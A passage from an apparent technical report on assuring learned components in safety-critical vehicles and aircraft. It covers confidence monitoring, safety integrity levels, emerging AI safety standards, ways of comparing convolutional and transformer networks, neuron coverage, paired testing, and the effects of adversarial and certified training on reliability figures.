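A fault tree describes average conditions, but a monitor can estimate whether a component is working properly right now. Using several monitors requires a way to combine their outputs. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, proposes one for another underwater vehicle, which comes from DARPA's Assured Autonomy program and follows a pipeline on the seafloor.

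One proposed method first uses closed-loop verification to prove that a model of the vehicle meets its mission requirements. The proof depends on assumptions that may fail at sea, so a monitor for each assumption gives the probability that it currently holds. Because a broken assumption doesn't necessarily cause an accident, the probability that all the relevant assumptions hold is a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe.

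Which assumptions are relevant depends on what the vehicle has detected. Three always matter: the vehicle is in a state that the proof covers, it responds to commands as modeled, and its pipeline readings are accurate enough. If the vehicle has detected no obstacle, it must also not have missed one. If it has detected an obstacle, the obstacle must be real and the measured distance must be accurate enough. (The paper's printed formula swaps missed and false obstacles, but its explanation gives them in this order.)

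Leaving out irrelevant assumptions makes the bound tighter. Suppose the six assumptions are independent and each has a 95% chance of holding. The chance that all six hold is 74%. When the vehicle has detected no obstacle, only four of them matter, and the chance that all four hold is 81%.

Ruchkin and colleagues warn against simply multiplying the probabilities that each assumption holds, because one blurry sonar image can break several assumptions at once. If four assumptions each hold with 95% probability and their dependence is unknown, the probability that all four hold lies between 80% and 95%. Overlap between failures raises this probability because it leaves more moments when nothing is wrong, but overlap also makes a detector and its backup more likely to fail together. Multiplying is therefore a fairly safe approximation for assumptions that must all hold, but a dangerous one for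 redundant components.

The bound depends on the accuracy of the monitors' probabilities. If a monitor reports 95% when its assumption holds only 80% of the time, no rule for combining the figures will correct the error. The paper proposes the combined monitor but does not test it. The plan was to learn the dependencies from training data and simulations, which might not include the conditions that matter most at sea.

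### What assurance levels promise

Many industries assign each piece of software an assurance level rather than a separate numerical target. The level sets how rigorously the software must be developed and checked. Levels in different industries look alike, but they relate to failure rates in different ways.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, connects most closely to numerical safety targets. Its safety integrity levels (SILs) apply to safety functions, such as shutting down a machine when someone opens its guard, and each level corresponds to a range of failure rates.

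| Level | Failures per demand, if demands are rare | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are frequent or continuous |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

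A detector that misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 is within the SIL 2 range for rare demands, meaning at most one a year. But a vehicle that meets ten obstacles an hour would have a miss every 100 hours on average, which is 1,000 times too often even for SIL 1.

The rates apply to the whole safety function. For hardware that wears out at random, engineers can calculate a failure rate from data on similar parts. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause and recur until someone changes the design. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes development and checking techniques for software, which become more demanding at higher levels. Most errors of a trained network are systematic too, because the same image produces the same wrong answer until someone retrains it.

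Carmakers use the safety standard ISO 26262. Under it, as Salako and Muhammad describe, engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or no level if ordinary quality management is enough. A life-threatening failure in a common driving situation gets ASIL D if drivers could hardly control it, but only ASIL B if nearly all of them could. This reduction does not apply to a driverless car because nobody is there to take over.

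An ASIL sets the rigor and independence of the work. ISO 26262 gives numerical targets only for random hardware failures. It focuses on faults, but a network can miss a pedestrian without any fault in its code or hardware. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers these performance limits.

Engineers can also split an ASIL between redundant parts, for example by replacing one ASIL D element with two ASIL B elements. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) explains that this relies on redundancy and diversity. The split resembles an AND gate, but with ASILs instead of probabilities. Both depend on the parts failing independently, and two networks trained on the same images may not be independent enough to justify the split.

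In civil aviation, numerical targets such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours apply to the aircraft's systems. For software, each DO-178C level instead sets objectives the developer must meet.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

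The largest drop is between levels C and D, because level D leaves out most of the objectives on detailed design and source code. Those objectives are also the hardest for a neural network to meet, which helps explain why early certification efforts have concentrated on functions where a failure would do little harm.

### Do higher levels mean fewer failures?

More checking probably leaves fewer errors, as Neogi grants, but the evidence that a higher level leads to a lower failure rate is thin.

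In principle, operating records could show whether conventional software developed to level A fails less often than software developed to level B. Suppose level B software caused a failure once in 10 million flight hours and level A software once in a billion. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have about 15 level B failures in three years and probably no level A failures. The difference would be clear, even though the record would be too short to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

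The comparison would have to include failures that a backup concealed, which may never appear in an accident report. It would also have to compare functions of similar difficulty. Designers tend to keep the most critical functions simple and give them more backups, so a better record at level A might have little to do with the extra objectives.

The doubt is greater for learned components because many objectives check code against written requirements, which a perception network largely lacks. A developer could document and review every step of training and still produce a detector that misses most people in fog. The level would describe the care taken in development but not how often the detector fails, which would depend mainly on the data.

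### What standards ask of learned components

In 2024, ISO and IEC published their first general document on AI in safety functions, the technical report TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to the report, established safety standards do not yet cover AI, and some forbid it. The report offers guidance rather than requirements, and its main tool is an example classification with two scales.

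One scale classifies technology by how well existing methods fit it. Engineers can develop class I technology under existing standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing. For class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. A single component may include technology from several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the trained model is more likely class II or III.

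The other scale describes how the technology affects safety. At level A1, it is part of a safety function and can make decisions automatically. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. At level D, engineers have separated it well enough that it cannot affect the safety function.

Suppose an underwater vehicle has a learned obstacle detector and a conventional sonar that triggers an emergency stop. If the stop is the safety function, the detector is outside it, but every miss places a demand on the stop. The detector is therefore at level C. If its miss rate rises tenfold, the stop has to act ten times as often because of misses, and accidents rise in proportion. The classification describes the detector's role but sets no limit on its miss rate.

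A successor, TS 22440, will turn this guidance into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute, describes Part 1 as covering processes, methods and architectures, for use with existing safety standards. In June 2026, ISO listed all three parts as committee drafts and TS 25570, on assessing the reliability of AI systems, as a working draft. TS 25570 may be more relevant to failure probabilities.

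For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, calls for a convincing argument that a vehicle's AI creates no unreasonable risk. It covers machine learning in general but not the details of deep neural networks. The final draft has a clause on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and another on choosing metrics and thresholds. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

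*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists several sources from which developers derive the requirements on the AI: the vehicle's safety requirements, a definition of the possible inputs, safety analyses and weaknesses discovered in operation. Its worked example is a module that detects whether an automated car is inside its permitted operating area.

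*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that developers may also have to adjust requirements that the AI system cannot meet. For example, if a network can't estimate a battery's charge to within 2%, the designers could accept 5% and keep a larger reserve. This is reasonable only if they recalculate the risk for the whole vehicle, because otherwise they would just be lowering the requirement to fit the network.

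UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also requires a safety case. It lists topics that the argument must address and requires developers to track safety indicators in operation, but developers set the acceptable values themselves.

Aviation's planned standard for machine learning, ARP6983 / ED-324, specifies a process, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) titled it a "Process Standard". The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE began work in 2019 and in August 2025 still hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, listed it as a draft with a target date of December 31. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, noted that the first issue covers only networks that learn from labeled examples. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for mid-2027.

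The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules at the same time. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also published a proposed new issue of its guidance, extended to cover reinforcement learning and operations where the human may be remote or absent.

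In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says the amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. The evidence includes data management, robustness tests and monitoring in service, but the paper gives no failure rate. EASA's AI levels, from 0 to 3, describe how people and the AI share the work, so they are not assurance levels.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Main demand |
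|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024, to be revised | An argument, with metrics and thresholds |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024 | None, since it is guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Committee drafts as of June | A process |
| UL 4600 | Third edition published in 2023 | An argument |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft as of October | A process |
| EASA's specifications | Proposed in November 2025 | A process, with evidence in proportion to the risk |

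None of these documents sets a failure probability that every learned component must meet. A developer who needs one has to derive it from the safety assessment of the whole system. In 2025, Pai proposed an initial method for this, using an aircraft emergency braking system as an example. The method derives minimum performance targets for the learned obstacle detector, and for the neural network inside it, from the system's numerical safety objectives.

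Such a target can depend heavily on people, as an invented example shows. Suppose the aircraft can hit an obstacle at most once in 10 million hours, an obstacle appears once in 1,000 hours, and the pilots overlook 1 in 100. The detector can then miss at most 1 obstacle in 100. About 300 test encounters without a miss would demonstrate this with 95% confidence. But EASA warns that people may trust an AI system too much. If pilots come to rely on the alert and overlook half of the obstacles that the detector misses, the detector can miss at most 1 in 5,000, and the test needs about 15,000 encounters without a miss.

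## Can components with different architectures be compared on one scale?

A requirement such as "miss at most 1 obstacle in 100" applies to any obstacle detector, whatever its architecture (the arrangement of its network's layers and connections). But a buyer may also want to know which of two detectors is better. One might be a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image to pick out local patterns, and the other a transformer, which cuts the image into patches and computes how each patch relates to the rest. The buyer can rank them using numbers from their developers only if those numbers measure the same thing.

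### What has to match

The table shows six ways in which the numbers for two centerline networks could fail to match.

| What must match | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The estimate is within 2 meters of the truth | The aircraft stays within 2 meters of the line |
| Definition of failure | One bad estimate | Ten bad estimates in a row |
| Unit | Per image | Per taxi run |
| Operational profile | Clear afternoons | A whole winter |
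| Confidence level | Best estimate | 99% upper bound |
| Kind of evidence | Failures counted in a test | Proofs about selected images |

If developers publish their failure and test counts, a difference in confidence level is easy to correct for. With 3 failures in 10,000 images, the best estimate of the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, the 95% upper bound is about 8 in 10,000 and the 99% upper bound is about 10 in 10,000. The same test can produce figures that differ by a factor of more than three.

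The other mismatches require more information. To convert a rate per image into a rate per taxi run, an engineer must know how errors cluster. Applying a new definition of failure requires the network's original outputs, because a count of single bad estimates doesn't show how often ten occurred in a row. An engineer can't convert proofs about selected images into a failure rate without making assumptions about all the other images.

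Upper bounds can mislead even when all six things match, because if two identical networks are tested without failures, the one tested longer gets the smaller upper bound.

### When the ranking depends on the weather

Detector A fails on 0.1% of images in clear weather and 10% in fog. Detector B fails on 0.5% in clear weather and 2% in fog. If f is the share of images with fog, their overall failure rates are

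A: 0.001(1 − f) + 0.10f

B: 0.005(1 − f) + 0.02f

A and B have equal failure rates when f is 0.004/0.084, or about 4.8%. A is better at an airport with 1% fog, where its failure rate is 0.2% and B's is 0.5%, but B is better at an airport with 20% fog, where its failure rate is 0.8% and A's is 2.1%. An engineer who knows only that fog makes up between 1% and 3% of use can still choose A. If the range is 3% to 8%, either component could have the lower failure rate, so the engineer can't choose on that basis alone.

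The weather mix doesn't matter when one component dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good in every situation and better in at least one. A detector C that fails on 0.1% of images in clear weather and 2% in fog dominates both A and B, so its overall failure rate is no higher than theirs whatever the share of fog. But neither A nor B dominates the other, so dominance gives only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs but not all.

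Dominance is harder to find when there are many situations. If two detectors are equally good on average and their differences are random, the chance that one of them wins in all k situations is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which is 50% for two situations but 1 in 16,384 for 15. Real differences are less random, since a better detector often does better in many conditions. Even so, proving dominance requires enough data in every situation, including rare ones such as fog at dawn.

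### Measures whose meaning changes with the architecture

Some common measures are not comparable between architectures, even when both networks process the same scenes. One is the certified distance, within which no change to an image can alter the network's answer. Researchers measure this distance using different norms. Randomized smoothing uses the L2 norm, which combines the changes in all color values, while the L∞ norm is the largest change in any single value.

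Suppose one network is certified up to an L2 distance of 0.5 on a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, and another has an L∞ certificate for changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in each color value. Neither guarantee is stronger, because each covers changes that the other doesn't. The L2 certificate covers a change of 127 steps in a single value, which exceeds the L∞ limit of 2. The L∞ certificate covers a change of 2 steps in all 150,528 values at once, which is an L2 distance of about 3, far above the L2 limit of 0.5.

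The size of the input also affects the comparison. If a network first shrinks the camera image to half its width and height, it receives a quarter as many values. Brightening the whole scene then produces half the L2 distance it would at full size, so the same certified distance covers about twice as much brightening.

How many images a verifier can prove robust depends partly on how well it suits the architecture, which is one reason so many transformer checks in the 2026 competition remained undecided. Suppose a verifier proves 60% of images robust for a convolutional network and runs out of time on 5%, while for a transformer it proves 45% and runs out of time on 40%. The true share of robust images is between 60% and 65% for the convolutional network and between 45% and 85% for the transformer. The transformer may well be more robust, despite having fewer proofs.

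Most classifiers also attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each answer. The score is a probability only if the network is calibrated, meaning that answers scored 0.9, for example, are right 90% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 image classifiers on nine qualities, including calibration. The average calibration error was 0.0337 for 24 vision-language models, which classify an image by matching it to text, and 0.0044 for the corresponding standard classifiers. A rule such as "hand over to the backup below 0.9" would therefore have different effects in the two kinds of network.

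Engineers can rescale the scores with labeled images, but only for conditions like those in the images. Even well-calibrated scores may not be useful. A network that is right 80% of the time and always reports 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone spot a wrong answer.

The error model from the first taxiing study has a similar limitation because it relies on features from one of the network's own layers. Asaadi and colleagues expected that each implementation would need its own solution. For a transformer, an engineer would have to choose a different layer. That choice could widen or narrow the margins, so a narrower margin is not evidence of a better network. It would be fairer to compare the widths only after checking, on the same new images, that about 95% of each network's errors fall within its 95% margins.

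### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced it as a stricter counterpart to code coverage. Ten random inputs executed all the code of each of 15 networks but activated at most 34% of the neurons in any of them.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the network and the number of inputs. The 10,000 test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three small convolutional networks. With only ten random images, the network that reached 83.6% on the full test set had the lowest coverage of the three, at 25.7%.

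The threshold also matters. *DeepGauge* (2018) reported that typical outputs vary widely between neurons, so a level that is high for one may be ordinary for another. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, measured coverage for networks of different depths. The table shows some of their results for two families of convolutional networks, VGG and ResNet, on the same 10,000 small photographs. Unlike VGG networks, ResNets have shortcuts that let signals skip layers.

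| Threshold | VGG, 11 layers | VGG, 19 layers | ResNet, 21 layers | ResNet, 54 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 82.5% | 77.1% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| 0.6 | 71.0% | 66.1% | 90.2% | 83.8% |
| 0.9 | 21.3% | 17.1% | 43.1% | 20.4% |

On the same images, the 54-layer ResNet has the highest coverage at a threshold of 0.45 but lower coverage than the 11-layer VGG at 0.9. Li and colleagues conclude that coverage falls as depth increases, but among their three smallest networks, which they tested on handwritten digits, the deepest had the highest coverage at every threshold.

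Language transformers apply the same neurons to every fragment of a text, so testers must also choose how to combine each neuron's outputs. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) averaged them over all the fragments. With a threshold of 0.75, their classification tests covered 37% of the neurons in Llama-2, 70% in T5 and 83% in BERT. With a threshold of 0.25, they covered more than 96% in all three. These figures don't show which model was tested most thoroughly, let alone which is most reliable.

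A newer measure, Neural Coverage (NLC), avoids thresholds by measuring how much neurons' outputs vary, separately and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that more testing can reduce this measure. If two inputs produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's inventors proposed ignoring any input that lowers the value, but then the result depends on the order of the inputs. It is 100 if the larger outputs come first and 62.5 if the smaller ones do.

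In an experiment with standard image classifiers, shuffling the test images changed the value by up to 10.4%. The last layer contributed more than 89% of the total for every network. Kim and colleagues suggest reporting each layer separately, but acknowledge that this gives only a partial ordering of test sets. Reporting by layer wouldn't help compare architectures, because a 16-layer network and a 50-layer network have no matching layers.

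### Does coverage predict faults?

Coverage could still be useful for testing a single network if higher coverage meant finding more faults. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, examined this with five networks and four image datasets. They grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault. They found no correlation between coverage and the number of faults that natural images revealed. Earlier studies had mostly used adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network and tend to raise coverage.

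Ren and colleagues tested whether the errors themselves cause that rise. They took 5,000 inputs that a language model classified correctly and added either 5,000 altered versions that it misclassified or 5,000 similarly altered versions that it still classified correctly. On average, the misclassified versions raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the others. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so the effect is probably real, but it is too small to be of much use. Coverage was better at reflecting the variety of the test inputs, doing so in 26 of 33 configurations by one definition of variety and 30 of 33 by another.

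Variety can also be measured without looking inside the network under test. For each image, Aghababaeyan and colleagues used a separate network, VGG-16, to produce a list of features. If V is the table of these lists, with one row per image, the geometric diversity of the test set is

G = det(V Vᵀ)

This diversity score is the squared volume that the rows span, which is small when the images resemble each other. Unlike coverage, it correlated with the number of faults. A test set gets the same score whichever network it tests, so a buyer could use the score to check whether two developers' test sets were equally varied, though it does not measure the components themselves.

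*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarizes a finding from earlier work that is more relevant to ranking components: a network with high neuron coverage is not necessarily robust, or vice versa.

### Convolutional networks against transformers

Measuring robustness directly avoids the problems with coverage, but comparing architectures still requires care. Early studies reported that vision transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks. Some compared a transformer with 86 million parameters to a convolutional network with 25 million and trained the two differently.

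*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) more fairly compares ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million. After 100 passes through the same training images, their accuracy on ordinary photographs was 76.9% and 76.8%. The table shows their accuracy under two kinds of attack. For the attack that makes small pixel changes, both networks had also trained on attacked images.

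| Attack | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 with borrowed methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to every pixel | 26.4% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Patches of misleading texture | 19.7% | 47.7% | 52.4% |

The transformer's advantages against pixel changes and texture patches came from its activation function and training, not from self-attention, the feature that defines a transformer. Its lead against pixel changes disappeared when the researchers replaced the ReLU in the convolutional network with GELU, a smoother function that transformers normally use. Its lead against texture patches disappeared when they trained ResNet-50 on altered and mixed images, as they had done with DeiT-S.

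The transformer kept its lead on unfamiliar images. With the default training methods, it was ahead by 9 percentage points on difficult natural photographs and by 4.7 on images without their usual textures. The researchers attributed most of this lead to the architecture. Within a year, however, *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) found that a newer convolutional network could match the best transformers, and concluded that there was "no clear winner". *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reported that convolutional networks with a few design changes could outperform transformers on unfamiliar images.

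The 2025 study by Hesse and colleagues compared many more models. They excluded convolutional networks from before 2020, matched the convolutional and transformer groups for size to within a million parameters, and balanced the training methods. Both groups had an average accuracy of 81%. On images with blur, noise and similar damage, the convolutional networks kept 62% of their accuracy and the transformers kept 69%. On drawings, silhouettes and other unfamiliar styles, they kept 54% and 62%, respectively.

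The researchers conclude that transformers are better in almost every respect, but advise caution because they had less control over this comparison than over their others. Only three of the differences were significant at the usual 5% level, and these did not include the difference in robustness to deliberate attacks (11% compared with 20%).

Other tests give different rankings. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested whether networks can recognize objects from fragments of their outlines. Among models trained on the same images, convolutional networks were right 32.5% of the time and transformers 31.2%, not a significant difference. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of transformer failures, reports that transformers are especially vulnerable to changes in an image's phase, which determines where its patterns of light and dark fall.

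The label "transformer" or "convolutional" is a poor substitute for testing the component. Hesse and colleagues combined their nine qualities into one score by expressing each quality as a number of standard deviations from the average model, then taking a weighted average. The five highest-scoring models were three transformers and two convolutional networks. None of the five beats the others on every quality. For example, the top model, EVA02-B/14, is slightly more accurate than the third-placed ConvNeXtV2-B but less well calibrated and less robust to attacks.

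A single score hides such trade-offs. With the default weights, a component can make up for being one standard deviation less accurate by being one standard deviation smaller. That may be reasonable for a phone app, but not for an aircraft. Users can change the weights, which may change the ranking.

### Is a failure probability enough?

One response to these difficulties is to ignore what is inside the component and count its failures. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* calls its method "model-agnostic" because it estimates the chance of a misclassification without depending on the type of network. It argues that every practical application has an acceptable level of risk, so engineers need only show that failures are rare enough, not impossible. Engineers can also use a failure probability to compare a network with a conventional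 program or a human, neither of which has layers or neurons. This measure also suits buyers, who often can't inspect a supplier's network.

Even this method needs a small change before it can compare two classifiers fairly. Where it has no data, it takes the correct labels from the classifier itself, so two classifiers could be scored against different labels. Using the same independent labels for both would solve this.

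The opposing view is that a failure probability leaves out evidence about how the component works, which matters in untested conditions. For example, suppose two detectors each fail on 0.1% of images in familiar conditions, but one recognizes aircraft by their shape and the other relies partly on the gray pavement behind them. In snow, the shape-based detector fails 5% of the time and the other fails 50%. If 1% of use is in snow, their overall failure rates are about 0.15% and 0.6%, but they would score the same in a test without snow.

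To look for this kind of weakness, Hesse and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of images and measured how much accuracy fell. Among their 326 models, those that relied less on the background also tended to be more robust. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) compares networks by how much they depend on coarse and fine patterns in an image. It reports that transformers tend to use more robust features than convolutional networks, although some of the best convolutional networks are comparably robust. It also reports that the number of parameters doesn't predict robustness.

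The disagreement is about whether such evidence can predict failure rates in untested conditions. Results so far suggest that it can sometimes indicate which of two networks is likely to do better, but not by how much. Neuron coverage also seemed a plausible measure of a network's inner workings but turned out to be a poor guide to natural faults, which is a reason for caution. A proposed measure should have to predict failures in conditions that researchers deliberately held out, such as snow.

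The two views are partly compatible. If engineers have evidence that a detector relies on the background, they can test it against new backgrounds and measure its failure rate. They can also use the evidence to help set the prior in a Bayesian calculation of failure probability. If neither is possible, they can report the evidence alongside the failure probability and use the evidence to choose between components with similar probabilities.

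### Testing both components on the same inputs

The most direct comparison is a paired test, in which both components process the same inputs. This ensures that neither gets an easier set, and it usually requires fewer inputs than two separate tests. The table shows an invented result for 10,000 independent images.

| | B is right | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A is right | 9,880 | 10 |
| A fails | 30 | 80 |

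A fails on 110 images and B on 90. If these totals came from two separate sets of 10,000 images, the difference would be unconvincing, because equally good networks would differ by at least this much about 16% of the time. Testing both networks on the same images gives much stronger evidence. If the networks were equally good, either one would be equally likely to be the one that fails on each of the 40 images where only one fails. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would then happen only about 0.2% of the time. Separate tests would need about five times as many images per network to measure the difference as precisely.

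Paired tests can also reduce the work of labeling. When two classifiers give the same answer for an image, both are right or both are wrong, so the image doesn't affect the difference in their error counts. To find out which classifier is better, an engineer needs to label only the images on which they disagree. Measuring either classifier's failure rate still requires labels for the rest, or for a random sample of them.

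*DeepXplore* instead altered images until several networks disagreed on them. For three networks that read handwritten digits, it found 827, 1,073 and 1,968 such images, starting from 2,000 images for each network. The program searched for disagreements rather than sampling ordinary inputs, so these counts aren't failure rates. The method can't find mistakes that all the networks share.

If every image has a label, the paired table shows how often A and B fail on the same image. If they failed independently, both would fail on about 1 image in 10,000, but here they both fail on 80. B would therefore be a poor backup for A, though it may be the better choice of the two.

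Pairing cannot make up for a severe shortage of failures. Showing a difference at the usual 5% level requires at least six images on which the same network is right and the other is wrong. If the networks differ on only one image in a million, finding six takes about 6 million images. The same problem affects rare conditions. For the earlier pair of detectors that find 5 and 9 of 22 people in fog, the clearest possible result is that the better one finds the same five people and four more. Equally good detectors that differed on four people would still produce a split this one-sided 12.5% of the time.

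Networks that steer an aircraft differently are also hard to compare because they soon receive different camera images. Engineers can replay the same recorded images to both networks, but this doesn't show how one network's early mistakes would affect the images it receives later. In a simulator, they can compare whole taxi runs, starting each network from the same position in the same weather. For components with different sensors, such as a camera and a laser scanner, they can record both sensors on the same drive and compare the components scene by scene.

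A paired test still needs the right mix of conditions. If 1% of the test images showed fog, detector A from the earlier example would beat detector B. Adding more images in the same mix would increase confidence in A, even though B is the better choice for a foggy airport. Engineers should therefore weight paired results by situation, as they would with separate tests.

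## Does the way a component was trained change what its number means?

Training can matter as much as architecture, as it may have for the two taxiing networks that shared a design but were trained on data from different weather. It also affects how to interpret a component's number, because developers can train a network to score well on the measure a buyer will use to judge it.

### Normal and adversarial training

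In adversarial training, developers alter the training images to fool the network and teach it to classify the altered images correctly. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* compares this with normal training. The researchers changed each training image in ten small steps that increased the network's error, then trained on the result instead of the original. The failure probabilities below come from the newer sampling scheme, so they differ from the earlier workshop estimates.

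| Images | Test error, normal | Test error, adversarial | Failure probability, normal | Failure probability, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.00047 | 0.00018 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.085 | 0.163 | 0.315 | 0.097 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated failure probability by more than two-thirds. The two measures moved in opposite directions because test error is measured on the original photographs, while the failure probability is estimated on copies with random noise, in which each color value may change by up to a tenth of its range. The normally trained network gets almost a third of these noisy copies wrong.

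Taken at face value, these figures mean the adversarially trained network is better only if more than about 26% of the images in service are as noisy as the copies.

The adversarially trained network appears to make fewer mistakes on noisy copies (9.7%) than on clean test photographs (16.3%), which is odd because noise rarely helps a classifier. One likely reason is that the failure estimates include images from the training set. The MNIST estimate covers 70,000 cells, which matches the number of images in the whole MNIST collection, and 60,000 of those images are for training.

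Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison on object detectors for two vehicles. They report average precision, a score for finding and labeling objects, where 1 is perfect. For the underwater vehicle, adversarial training lowered average precision on test images from 0.92 to 0.85, but the estimated failure probability still fell. For a small ground robot that recognizes traffic signs, average precision dropped from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warn that a loss this large could make the detector less reliable overall. The loss was also uneven across signs, with precision barely changing for "cross" signs but falling from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs.

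The researchers offer a rule of thumb that reliability is generalizability times robustness. Suppose adversarial training raises robustness from 0.80 to 0.95 for both vehicles. Using average precision as a proxy for generalizability, the product rises from 0.73 to 0.81 for the underwater vehicle but falls from 0.79 to 0.76 for the ground robot. The formula is only an intuition, but it shows how the same training method can help one component and harm another.

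### When training improves the measure more than the component

Another way to measure robustness is to attack the network and record how much the attack must change an image before the network misclassifies it. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the average distance more than tenfold, from 0.032 to 0.337, but reduced the failure probability only about threefold. A buyer who saw only the attack result might greatly overestimate how much the training reduced the failure probability.

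An attack can also miss mistakes, so the distance it finds is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest one. Many attacks follow the gradient, which measures how a small change to each color value would affect the network's error. A defense that rounds off the colors or adds a random step may make the gradient flat or erratic, so that the attack finds nothing. The mistakes are still there, and an attacker can find them by estimating the gradient another way. Researchers have broken many published defenses like this. An attack result is therefore much stronger evidence if someone other than the developer designed the attack specifically for that defense.

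Proofs avoid this problem, but a verifier can fail to prove a network robust even when mistakes are extremely rare. Dong and colleagues ran a verifier on one image for each of their four networks, and it could not prove any of them robust. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, their sampling method estimated the chance of a mistake around that image at about 2 in 10²². Either a mistake exists but is extraordinarily rare, or the verifier's bounds were too loose to prove that none exists.

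Certified training makes the verifier's bounds tighter. It reduces the worst error that the bounds allow anywhere in a region around each image, whereas ordinary training reduces the error on the image itself. The tiny network in the earlier verification example never had an output above 1, but simple bounds allowed 2. Certified training would penalize the network for the bound of 2 and push it toward weights for which the bound is close to the actual maximum output. Such weights limit what the network can compute, so it usually classifies fewer ordinary images correctly.

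The invented figures below show what this can do to a comparison.

| | Normal training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on ordinary images | 84% | 75% |
| Correct and actually robust | 65% | 62% |
| Correct and proved robust | 40% | 60% |

The second network has a much larger share of images with proofs, but it is slightly less robust than the first and makes more ordinary mistakes. Its proofs are still valid, so it may be the right choice for an engineer who needs a guarantee for particular inputs. But someone who uses the share of proved images to estimate the failure rate would pick the wrong network.

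### Fifty networks from one recipe

Even identical training can produce different components. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the seed. They also fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times. BiT had already learned from a huge image collection, and fine-tuning trained it further on a smaller dataset. The 30 resulting copies differed only in the seed and in how they set the starting weights of the newly added part.

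The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in parentheses. The damaged images come from a benchmark that applies each kind of damage at several intensities, and the figures here are for the highest.

| Images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
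| Bright | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

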